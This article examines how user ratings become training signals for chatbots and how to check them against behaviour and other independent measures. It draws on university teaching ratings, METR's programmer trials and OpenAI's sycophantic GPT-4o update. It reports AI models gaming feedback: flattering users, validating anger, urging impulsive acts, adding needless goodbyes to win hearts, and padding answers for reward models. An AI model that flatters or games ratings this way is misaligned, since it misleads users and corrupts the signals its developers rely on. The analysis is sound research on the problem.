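# Checking self-report training signals against behaviour and other independent measures

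## How people's reports become training signals, and what a check on them must show

Self-report training signals are people's statements about an AI system's output, or its effect on them, that a developer uses to train the system or to choose between versions of it. Examples include a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, a preference between two answers, and a reply to a satisfaction survey. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on these signals because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

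The developer uses a thumbs-up as a stand-in for a *target outcome*, such as a correct answer, something learned, or a lasting benefit to the user. Reports never match that outcome perfectly, since a reader may like a fluent answer that is wrong. The *baseline gap* is the mismatch that exists before a system is trained on the reports. *Signal degradation* is a weakening of the link between report and outcome caused by optimising for the report. One measurement before optimisation can reveal a baseline gap, but showing degradation takes at least two, one before optimisation and one after.

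Either way, the researcher needs a *validation measure*, which is a second measure, such as a test score or an expert's verdict, that shows whether the report still tracks the target outcome. It is *held out* if the developer has not used it to train the system or to choose between versions. It helps only if it does not go wrong in the same places as the report. Two measures that make the same mistake have a *shared error*, and their agreement is little evidence that the report is accurate.

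### From a thumbs-up to a reward

The process starts with collecting people's reports. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and had them rank different outputs for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. They acknowledged that this procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

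Companies with many users have a cheaper source of training signals, the thumbs-up. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that thumbs-up ratings cost the provider nothing, serve its commercial interest in satisfied users, and could help tailor answers to each person. They also list reasons to distrust these ratings, which explain fairly well where the baseline gap comes from. People reward answers that support their biases, and they rate answers before any later harm appears. They often cannot see what the chatbot did, for instance whether a booking went through. A few rate strategically, to push the system towards harmful behaviour.

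Ratings also interrupt the user, so some researchers prefer to learn from what users do anyway. But *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that such data suffer from selection bias and contain no definite negatives, since a user who does not react to an answer has not necessarily rejected it.

One case at Meta shows the whole route from report to reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They call it an implicit signal, but it counts here as a self-report because a user who holds a finger on a message and picks a heart is stating an opinion of it. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, and the hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a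 conversation.

People rate only some of a system's replies, and during training the system writes many new ones that nobody has rated. To score those as well, the developer usually trains a *reward model*, a second model that predicts what people would say about a reply and puts a number on it. With preferences between pairs, the usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

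P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean even odds, a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance that people prefer it, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the replies people chose more probable. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss for the preference models behind Meta's social chatbots.

Thumbs and hearts each rate a single reply rather than compare two, so a reward model trained on them is a yes-or-no classifier. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples of up to ten conversation turns each, and over-represented replies with hearts so that they made up 10% of the data. The resulting model reflected the habits of the people who give hearts. It gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since users seldom give hearts to refusals, and it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual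 ones.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The *optimisation pressure* on a measure is how far the language model moves towards a high score on it, whether through reinforcement learning or repeated selection. Ouyang and colleagues note that the developer can repeat the cycle by collecting fresh comparisons on the improved model and training a new reward model on them. Developers can also train without a reward model. Williams and colleagues trained directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels using KTO, a method that doesn't need pairs of replies.

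In commercial systems the reward usually combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, whose relative weights shape the final behaviour. The company wrote it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update, trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, that had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to agree and flatter more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Han and colleagues kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and gave the predicted heart a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which produced baseline, moderate and aggressive versions of the same model.

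The last stage, choosing between versions, is also a form of optimisation, though this is easy to overlook. In an A/B test, the company gives different versions to randomly assigned users and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Han and colleagues counted heart reactions over at least a million prompts for each version. The moderate version drew 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the aggressive version 28% more, raising the share of messages that received one from 0.1% to 0.11% and 0.128% respectively.

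The training data, the reward and the evaluation therefore all relied on the same heart signal. Other measures showed side effects. Helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and by 16% in the aggressive one, while the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8% respectively. In some conversations the aggressive version said goodbye on every turn. Han and colleagues traced this to the training data, where messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The helpfulness score was not a held-out measure, since a helpfulness reward model had the largest weight in the training. But because the training was pushing the score up, its fall is much more informative than a rise would have been.

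Applying a measure to new data does not make the measure itself held out. Nie and colleagues keep the conversations for offline evaluation completely separate from those for training, which guards against a model that has memorised its examples. But one of the reward models that scores the new conversations also guided the training. Similarly, Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. This shows that the preference carries over to new raters, but they may still like the same wrong answers as the original raters.

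### Goodhart's law

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They then distinguish the ways this can happen. For reports about AI, the important distinction is between selecting and intervening.

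Selection means picking the highest-scoring of the existing options. If the proxy is the goal plus noise, the top scorers owe their scores partly to noise, so their true value falls short of their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional form and regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. In the extremal form, which is worse, selection carries the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A reward model trained only on ordinarily polite replies is in the same position when it has to score a reply full of exclamation marks.

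El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the discrepancy between measure and goal, specifically on the tails of its distribution. If very large errors are not rare enough, selecting for higher scores increasingly selects for errors.

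The causal forms need no rare events, because somebody acts on the system and the action itself changes the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant use a school to illustrate. A teacher who drills test-taking skills works on a shared cause of two test scores, after which one score says less about the other. A teacher who simply alters the grades manipulates the metric and leaves learning where it was. (There is also an adversarial form, in which other agents with goals of their own work on the measure; the strategic raters described by Williams and colleagues would qualify.)

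Meta's goodbyes look like a causal case. Conversations that go well tend to end with a farewell and sometimes a heart, but adding a farewell does not make a conversation go well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem with length. If informative answers are both longer and better, a reward model may learn length as a feature, and optimising against that model then produces longer answers that are no better.

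### A worked example

Suppose that a user's report on a reply, R, is the sum of the benefit from the reply, V, and the flattery in it, F:

R = V + F

Let V and F be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. R then has variance 2, and its correlation with V is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which most researchers would consider good for a proxy.

If the developer only selects replies, keeping those with above-average reports, mean benefit and mean flattery among them both rise from 0 to 0.56. Half of the apparent gain is flattery, but users are better off. The correlation between R and V among these replies drops to 0.52 only because the reports now cover a narrower range, so a researcher who tracked the correlation alone would mistake an improvement for a problem.

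Suppose instead that training raises the flattery in every reply by 2 and lowers the benefit of every reply by 0.5, because flattery replaces useful criticism.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean benefit, V | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean flattery, F | 0 | 2 |
| Mean report, R | 0 | 1.5 |
| Correlation of R and V within the version | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Slope of V on R | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intercept of V on R | 0 | −1.25 |

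Reports go up by 1.5, but users are worse off. Within the new version, higher-rated replies are still better than lower-rated ones, and the correlation does not change. It depends only on how far each reply is from its own version's average, and adding the same amount to every reply does not affect that.

The damage appears in the regression line, which best predicts benefit from the report. Its slope is the covariance of R and V divided by the variance of R, which is 1/2 in both versions. Its intercept, mean V minus the slope times mean R, is 0 before training and −0.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −1.25 afterwards. The average benefit that goes with a report of 2 therefore drops from 1 to −0.25. Pooling the two versions in equal parts does not make the correlation a useful warning sign either. It falls to 0.49, which would still pass in many papers as support for the measure.

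Correlations within a version can reveal another kind of failure. If training makes flattery more uneven, heavy for some users and absent for others, so that its variance rises from 1 to 4, the correlation falls to 0.45 and the slope to 0.2. The report is then a less reliable measure of which replies are good, regardless of how the averages change. A check therefore has to compare levels between versions as well as correlations within a version.

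People who study tests already know about these problems. One tradition in education, as *From Incremental Validity to Decision Utility* explains, calls a test biased if it systematically over- or under-predicts outcomes for groups with the same score. The standard check looks for differences in slope and intercept between the groups. *Virtual Reality and Gamification for Assessing Technical Aptitude, Cognitive Abilities, and Personality* applies it to men and women in the selection of surgeons, regressing later performance on test score and gender. The same method works with the old and new versions in place of the two groups. Survey researchers similarly require scalar invariance, which means that questions must have equal intercepts in both groups before anyone compares the groups' averages. Without it, as *Working Adults' Intentions to Participate in Microlearning* notes, one group may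 give systematically higher ratings because of its own norms. The users of the flattering version in the worked example are such a group.

The habit of looking at correlations has even shaped definitions. In *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, Maul (2013) objects that psychologists usually define the distortion from a measuring method as extra *variance* in the scores. This definition excludes a bias that shifts everyone's score without changing the variance, which is the kind of bias shown in the table.

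Medicine has made the same mistake. Doctors treated ventricular arrhythmias, disturbances of the heart's rhythm, as a stand-in for death from heart disease because patients who had more of them died more often. A drug that reduced arrhythmias won approval, but *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that later trials found a significantly higher risk of cardiac death among patients on the drug. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It can arise when a treatment affects the outcome directly, without acting through the stand-in. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* therefore separates the question of whether the stand-in predicts survival from the question of whether changes that a treatment produces in the stand-in predict changes in survival, since evidence on the first does not settle the second.

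Much of the evidence for the Love reaction is of the first kind. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That is a correlation across users of a chatbot not yet trained to win hearts. Han and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95, across ten models, between the hearts their reward model predicted and the change in hearts that followed. This does compare levels between versions, but it compares predicted hearts with real ones, and none of the ten models had been directly optimised for hearts. Neither correlation shows whether the extra 28% of hearts brought any extra retention, let alone any extra benefit.

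### What makes a second measure independent

Researchers can rarely observe benefit directly, so in practice they compare levels of some validation measure. Which measure to trust is an old problem in psychology. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, described reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Agreement between maximally similar methods of measuring a trait shows reliability, while agreement between maximally different methods shows what they called *convergent validity*. They treated every test as a union of a trait and a method, with scores that reflect both, so two tests that share a method can agree because of the method alone.

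In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. Much of what the classmates reported seems to have been general liking, the "halo effect" that psychologists had known about since 1920. Self-reports did no better when Campbell compared officers' ratings of their own leadership with ratings by their subordinates. Only one of 11 aspects of leadership passed the basic test that the two ratings of the same aspect should agree better than ratings of different aspects.

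In the worked example, a check that shares a method with the reports misses the fall in benefit. Suppose the developer validates R with a survey question to the same users, whose answer is V + F plus noise of variance 1. The answer correlates 0.82 with R, and its mean rises by 1.5 after training, so the survey appears to confirm an improvement that did not happen. A test of benefit that excludes flattery, measuring V plus noise of variance 1, correlates only 0.5 with R, but its mean falls by 0.5, which reveals the problem. About 126 users per version would give an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% level.

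Complete independence between methods is too much to expect. Campbell and Fiske treated independence as a matter of degree, and Maul describes the realistic aim as methods that are "differently flawed". *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness* gives the example of checking someone's own account of their courage by asking friends, family and colleagues, who will have their own illusions about the person but probably not the same ones.

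Researchers have four main ways to check people's reports about AI. The first is behaviour, meaning what people do afterwards, such as solving a problem without help or coming back the next day, though people may also come back because a chatbot flatters them. The second is third-party assessment, in which an expert or another model judges the output. This assessor was not the one being flattered, but may miss the same fluent mistakes. The third is bodily signals, such as heart rate or skin conductance, which don't depend on what people choose to say, though it can be unclear what the body is reacting to. The fourth is delayed follow-up, which questions or measures the same people days, weeks or months later, when their initial enthusiasm has faded and the conversation's consequences have had time to appear. If the follow-up is another questionnaire, it still relies on self-report, as the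 original rating did.

Any of the four can also become part of the training, and then it is no longer held out. This is already happening with behaviour. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), researchers added mouse movements and other implicit feedback to their reward models. The models then predicted people's preferences far more accurately, and the researchers trained language models on those predictions.

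## Ratings checked against measured performance: university teaching and programming

Universities were optimising for ratings long before AI developers were. Students in the United States were rating their professors in the 1920s, and nearly every college in North America now collects these ratings, often to help decide hiring, pay and promotion. A professor whose career depends on ratings has a reason to teach in ways that raise them, whether or not students learn more.

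Software developers, by contrast, aren't promoted for giving high estimates of how much time an AI tool saves them. If their estimates are still wrong, the error is part of the baseline gap, which exists without any incentive. Researchers have checked both teaching ratings and developers' estimates against measured performance, using random assignment to make the comparison fair.

### Student ratings at the US Air Force Academy

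Ratings are usually hard to compare with learning because students choose their professors, so a popular professor may attract better students. Professors also tend to set and mark their own exams. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided both problems by using records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy.

The Academy's registrar assigns students at random to sections of the compulsory courses. Everyone teaching a course follows the same syllabus and gives the same exam at the same time. In calculus, one professor grades question 1 for every student, another grades question 2, and so on, so nobody can be lenient with their own class. The introductory calculus course also had no quizzes or assignments set by individual professors.

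Every student at the Academy must take further mathematics, physics and engineering courses that build on introductory calculus, again with randomly assigned professors. Carrell and West could therefore measure each calculus professor's effects on students' results in calculus and on the same students' results in the later courses. Both effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' results by about 5% of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.6% of the points in the course.

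Students of highly rated professors tended to do better in calculus but worse afterwards. Carrell and West ranked the professors by their average rating for "effectiveness in facilitating my learning". This ranking correlated +0.36 with the ranking by calculus results and −0.31 with the ranking by later results. The professor ranked last by later results was sixth by rating and seventh by calculus results.

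Even when students were asked directly how much they had learned, each extra point in the rating went with a calculus effect 0.59 standard deviations higher and an effect on later courses 0.47 standard deviations lower. The other five questions that Carrell and West report had the same pattern.

If the Academy had checked its ratings only against the calculus exam, it would have concluded that the ratings worked. But the exam seems to share an error with the ratings, even though it would ordinarily be an excellent validation measure because it is objective, identical for everyone and jointly marked. All the professors see the exam in advance, and Carrell and West suggest that some stick closely to the tested material while others teach more broadly. The first group's students would get better marks and give better ratings, but understand less of the calculus that later courses require. Consistent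 with this explanation, students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus but better in later courses.

Carrell and West acknowledge that this is speculation, and one of their alternative explanations would undermine later results as a measure too. Students who get a disappointing grade in calculus may work harder afterwards to make up for it. The professor would then get credit for an improvement in later courses that was due to the students' own effort.

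The negative relationship is also less certain than the rank correlations suggest. The rank correlation between calculus results and later results is −0.68, but it compares estimates that the statistical model has pulled towards the average. The model's figures for the underlying effects imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which is not distinguishable from zero. The ratings analysis uses the same adjusted estimates. An earlier version of the study (Carrell and West, 2008), which covered all subjects rather than calculus alone, found only that ratings were "poor predictors" of later achievement. It is safer to conclude that ratings reflect how students do at the end of a course but are a poor guide to what they retain, with some evidence from calculus that higher ratings go with worse later results.

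It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from incentives. Carrell and West have no data from before ratings affected careers, so they could show a gap between report and outcome but not signal degradation. Joint marking did rule out the most obvious way of gaming the ratings, which is to win goodwill with generous grades, and the gap was still there. Teaching to the exam remains a plausible way to raise ratings, and a professor can do it without intending to game them.

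### The case for student ratings

Defenders of student ratings rely mainly on multisection studies. These take a course whose sections have different instructors but the same final exam, and test whether the sections that give higher ratings also get higher marks. In 1981 Peter Cohen averaged 68 such studies, found a correlation of 0.43, and concluded that students are good at telling which teachers they learn from. The education researcher Herbert Marsh still regarded this as perhaps the best evidence for student ratings in 2007. Defenders also argue, reasonably, that students sit through the whole course and almost nobody else does.

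*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez, 2017) traced much of Cohen's figure to very small studies. With five sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, whereas with 100 sections 0.20 is enough. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will be those with very large correlations. The correlation was 0.92 in one study of five sections and 0.04 in the largest study, which had 190. Cohen had given every study the same weight. When Uttl and colleagues corrected his data for the small-study problem, the correlation fell to 0.27.

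They then ran their own search and found 97 studies:

| Studies included | Average correlation | After correcting for small studies |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.21) |
| The 34 that adjusted for students' prior ability or knowledge | 0.16 | −0.06 (95% interval −0.17 to 0.07) |

The adjustment matters because few of these studies assigned students at random. If a section happens to attract more able students, they may both score higher and enjoy the course more, which creates a correlation unrelated to the teaching. Uttl and colleagues concluded that ratings and learning are unrelated and that universities focused on learning may want to stop using ratings to judge their teachers.

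That conclusion is probably too strong, and the Academy's data show why. Individual students' abilities and one-off differences between classes cause most of the variation in exam results there. By Carrell and West's estimates, professors account for only about 4% of the variation between the average results of sections with 20 students. Even a perfect measure of each professor's contribution would therefore correlate at only about 0.21 with the results of a single section. Against that ceiling, a correlation of 0.12 is quite respectable, and even the adjusted studies cannot exclude a modest relationship. (The ceiling is itself a rough figure, because the estimate of the professors' effect is imprecise and other universities may have more variable teaching.)

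Carrell and West had random assignment, averaged over several sections per professor, and found a positive correlation between ratings and results in the same course. One of the best-designed studies therefore supports the specific claim that Cohen and Marsh defended. But the common final exam did not reveal the problem at the Academy. A larger or cleaner set of multisection studies would not help with this, since nearly all of them stop at the end of the course.

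A recent study of an AI tool found a similar gap between reported and measured learning. Metzger (2026), in *Autonomous LLM-generated Feedback for Student Exercises in Introductory Software Engineering Courses*, offered students at the University of Duisburg-Essen automatic feedback on their written exercises. The 68 users who answered a survey rated their own learning 4.0 out of 5 on average. Many students raised their scores by resubmitting exercises after reading the feedback, but those who improved more did not do better in the final exam. Metzger suspects that some students adjusted their answers until the AI accepted them, without understanding the material any better.

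Students who scored well on exercises they submitted only once got better exam results. Metzger counts this in the tool's favour, but those students may have already known the material. Use of the tool was also voluntary, and only about a fifth of its 314 users answered the survey, so the study is weak evidence about whether the tool works. Still, it shows that satisfied survey responses and rising exercise scores can agree when exam results support neither.

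### Developers' estimates of their own speed

The best-known check on programmers' beliefs about AI is a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 experienced developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task.

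Fixing the tasks before the coin flip was an important choice. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and AI can increase both without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues instead measured the effect on time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative S means AI saved time. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each between February and June 2025. When they were allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

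| Estimate for the 2025 trial | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. After finishing all their tasks, the developers believed AI had cut this to 80 minutes, but the measured time was 119. Their estimate of the time saved had changed by only four percentage points after months of direct experience.

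The METR trial is a much purer case of a baseline gap than student ratings. METR paid the developers by the hour, and no company was tuning a product to raise their estimates during the trial. The difficulty of the question is enough to explain the error without incentives. Each developer did each task once, either with AI or without it, and had to compare the time it took with a time nobody had observed. Their estimates could easily have reflected prior expectations instead. The outside experts, who had not used AI on these tasks, made forecasts that were even further off.

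Training on human preferences may have made Claude's help feel more useful than it was, and the trial cannot rule this out. But such training cannot explain why economists who only read about the study expected an even larger speed-up.

The "measured" times also rely on self-report, because the developers logged their own hours for each task. But logging how long a task took is much easier than judging how long it would have taken without AI, and the developers' optimism should, if anything, have biased the logs in AI's favour. The developers also recorded their screens, so the researchers could check whether they followed the rules on AI use. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of these recordings in roughly ten-second steps to see how the developers spent their time. The main doubt about the slowdown is how far it generalises. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations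 for it and found evidence for five, many of them specific to experts working on big, mature projects they know well.

In a later post on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) said that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust takeaway than the claim that AI slows developers down.

### What happened when METR repeated the trial

The slowdown has not lasted. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex that do programming tasks largely on their own. In February 2026 it reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also been in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically distinguishable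 from no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than either figure. The 19% slowdown describes a small group of experts using the tools of early 2025, and should not be quoted as the effect of AI on programming today.

METR expects a larger speed-up because the developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to persuade developers to take part.

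These selection effects seriously limit the trial's use as a check on self-reports. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the tasks that developers submit, but the trial doesn't measure the tasks they keep back, and they choose those based on their beliefs about AI. If a developer reported a very large speed-up and the trial measured a small one, that would have pointed to an error in the report in 2025. Now they could both be right, because the developer is thinking about all their work and the trial covers only the part they were willing to do without AI.

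Timing tasks has also become harder. Some developers work on something else while an agent runs, so it is unclear how many hours belong to each task. Others do different work when they have AI, or write more tests and documentation, which makes time saved a poor measure of value gained.

METR is considering several changes, including shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that every developer must do, and assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. The last change would prevent developers from holding back individual tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit people who refuse to give up AI. METR also wants to try more carefully designed questionnaires, even though it has shown how misleading developers' estimates can be.

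### Why behaviour is not always the better measure

Psychologists have often found that questionnaires and behavioural tasks meant to measure the same trait barely agree. They therefore have good reason to doubt that behaviour should be treated as the truth and reports as an approximation of it.

Impulsivity is a typical example. In the stop-signal task, participants press a key to show which way an arrow points, but must hold back if the arrow turns red. In theory, people who are slower to stop should be more impulsive. A study of 136 students found a correlation of 0.315 between stopping time and impulsivity scores, but later results were mixed. Michel, Garnier-Allain and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control*, tested 144 students following current recommendations for the task. They found no correlation between stopping time and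 the tendency to act rashly under strong emotion, and their analysis gave moderate evidence that the two are uncorrelated.

One explanation is that many tasks are unreliable, meaning that the same person gets quite different scores on different occasions. Random error of this kind weakens any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

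The Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how fast people sort words and pictures, is among the better tasks. But Machulska, Kleinke and Klucken (2022), in *Same same, but different*, cite a meta-analysis in which its scores correlated only 0.44 from one occasion to another. With that reliability, if the test's true correlation with a questionnaire is 0.5 and the questionnaire's reliability is 0.8, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.30. The dot-probe task, which measures what draws people's attention, often has a reliability close to zero, and then its scores can hardly correlate with anything.

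A well-made task can still have low reliability. A task that produces nearly the same effect in everyone is ideal for demonstrating that effect, but it leaves little difference between people to measure, so random error mostly determines how they rank. Machulska and colleagues call this the "reliability paradox".

Even perfectly reliable measures may disagree because they measure different things. On a questionnaire, people report how they typically behave across many situations, whereas a task usually captures their best performance in one situation at one moment. Somebody can concentrate very well for ten minutes in a laboratory and still put off all their work at home. Both measures would be accurate for this person, but the questionnaire would probably predict their exam results better.

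In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, Boon-Falleur, Bouguen and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of measuring self-control and perseverance, using nearly 4,000 sets of results from 97 French middle schools serving poorer areas. Pupils filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and a teacher filled in one about each pupil. Pupils also did a task, lasting nine minutes in total, in which they could either solve simple subtractions or watch entertaining videos. Before analysing the data, the researchers asked 114 colleagues which method would work best, and 65% chose the task.

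The task did worst overall. Correlations with an index of discipline, based on school records of lateness, absence and punishments, were 0.40 to 0.47 for the teachers' questionnaire, 0.13 to 0.27 for the pupils' questionnaire and 0.15 for the task. Because teachers might have done well simply by knowing which pupils were always in trouble, Boon-Falleur and colleagues tested whether each measure predicted changes in the following year, after accounting for the pupil's current record. The teachers' questionnaire again did best, and was the only measure that consistently predicted later grades.

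The task scores were about as stable from one year to the next as the questionnaire scores, so unreliability is not the whole explanation. The task's narrowness seems a better explanation, since nine minutes of subtraction shows very little of a pupil's behaviour, whereas a teacher has seen the pupil in class for months.

The result supports self-report less than the title suggests. The questionnaire that somebody else filled in did best, and the pupils' answers about themselves did only modestly better than the task. The pupils' questionnaire came first on just one outcome, time spent on homework, which the researchers had measured by asking the pupils. Pupils who wanted to look diligent could exaggerate both answers, so this is another case of shared error.

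These findings do not weaken the results from the Academy or from METR's first trial. A stop-signal task and an impulsivity questionnaire are both indirect measures of an unobservable trait, so when they disagree, it is unclear which is wrong. Hours spent on a task are much closer to what the developers were asked about, and later grades are much closer to lasting learning than a rating is. Machulska and colleagues describe a related principle, that a measure predicts behaviour best when both are equally general or equally specific. By this standard, a user's return to a chatbot the next day is a poor check on a rating of one answer's accuracy, even though returning is behaviour.

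Boon-Falleur and colleagues warn about using self-reports to judge whether an intervention has worked. After a school anti-bullying programme, pupils reported more violence than before, while teachers' reports and objective measures showed a decrease. The programme had made pupils more aware of bullying, so they reported incidents they would previously have ignored.

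## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings checked by more user ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI approved an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, mainly because the users who tried it liked it. The update had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so OpenAI was checking user ratings against little except more user ratings. The Air Force Academy, by contrast, could compare its students' ratings with later grades, and METR could compare its developers' estimates with hours of work.

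About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April. The rollout finished the next day, and users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. The new version also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

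### What had changed in training

OpenAI first explained the problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), where it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. In a longer explanation on 2 May, it wrote that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, improved memory of past conversations and fresher data. The update also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

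Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes like these can still encourage flattery when combined. Suppose the primary reward subtracts 1 point for flattery, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points for it. With only one of the changes, flattery still loses the model 0.6 points, so training discourages it, but with all three it gains the model 0.2 points, so training encourages it.

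### What the pre-launch checks showed

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, from a small share of users | Users liked it and came back more often |
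| Expert testing | Impressions of OpenAI's own specialists after long use | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because the launch process did not include one | None |

Two New York Times reporters, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one of these versions, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

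The offline and safety evaluations missed the sycophancy because OpenAI had not designed them to detect it. OpenAI was researching related issues, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of its launch process. The gap is hard to excuse because, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy. A test was also feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

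### Why the A/B test could not expose the fault

Flattery affected the A/B test results, unlike those of the offline evaluations, but it showed up as an improvement. In the worked example at the start, where reports rise while benefit falls, an A/B test that compares average reports would favour the new version. Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but it doesn't remove the effect of flattery on their ratings. Testing more users would make the result more precise without correcting that bias.

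All three of OpenAI's A/B measures were open to this shared error. The thumbs ratings were the same kind of data OpenAI had just added to the reward. Side-by-side preferences are answers to a different question, but they come from the same person at the same moment, before any bad advice has had consequences.

OpenAI treats usage as evidence that people find ChatGPT useful. Often it must be, but people may also return for the praise. A month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published research in which extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes for users. That correlation may exist because lonely or distressed people use chatbots more, but it was still a reason to check how users were doing by some other measure before treating a rise in daily use as good news.

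OpenAI also relied on user approval twice, first as a reward in training and then to choose HH over the other candidates. The test therefore added to the optimisation pressure it should have been checking.

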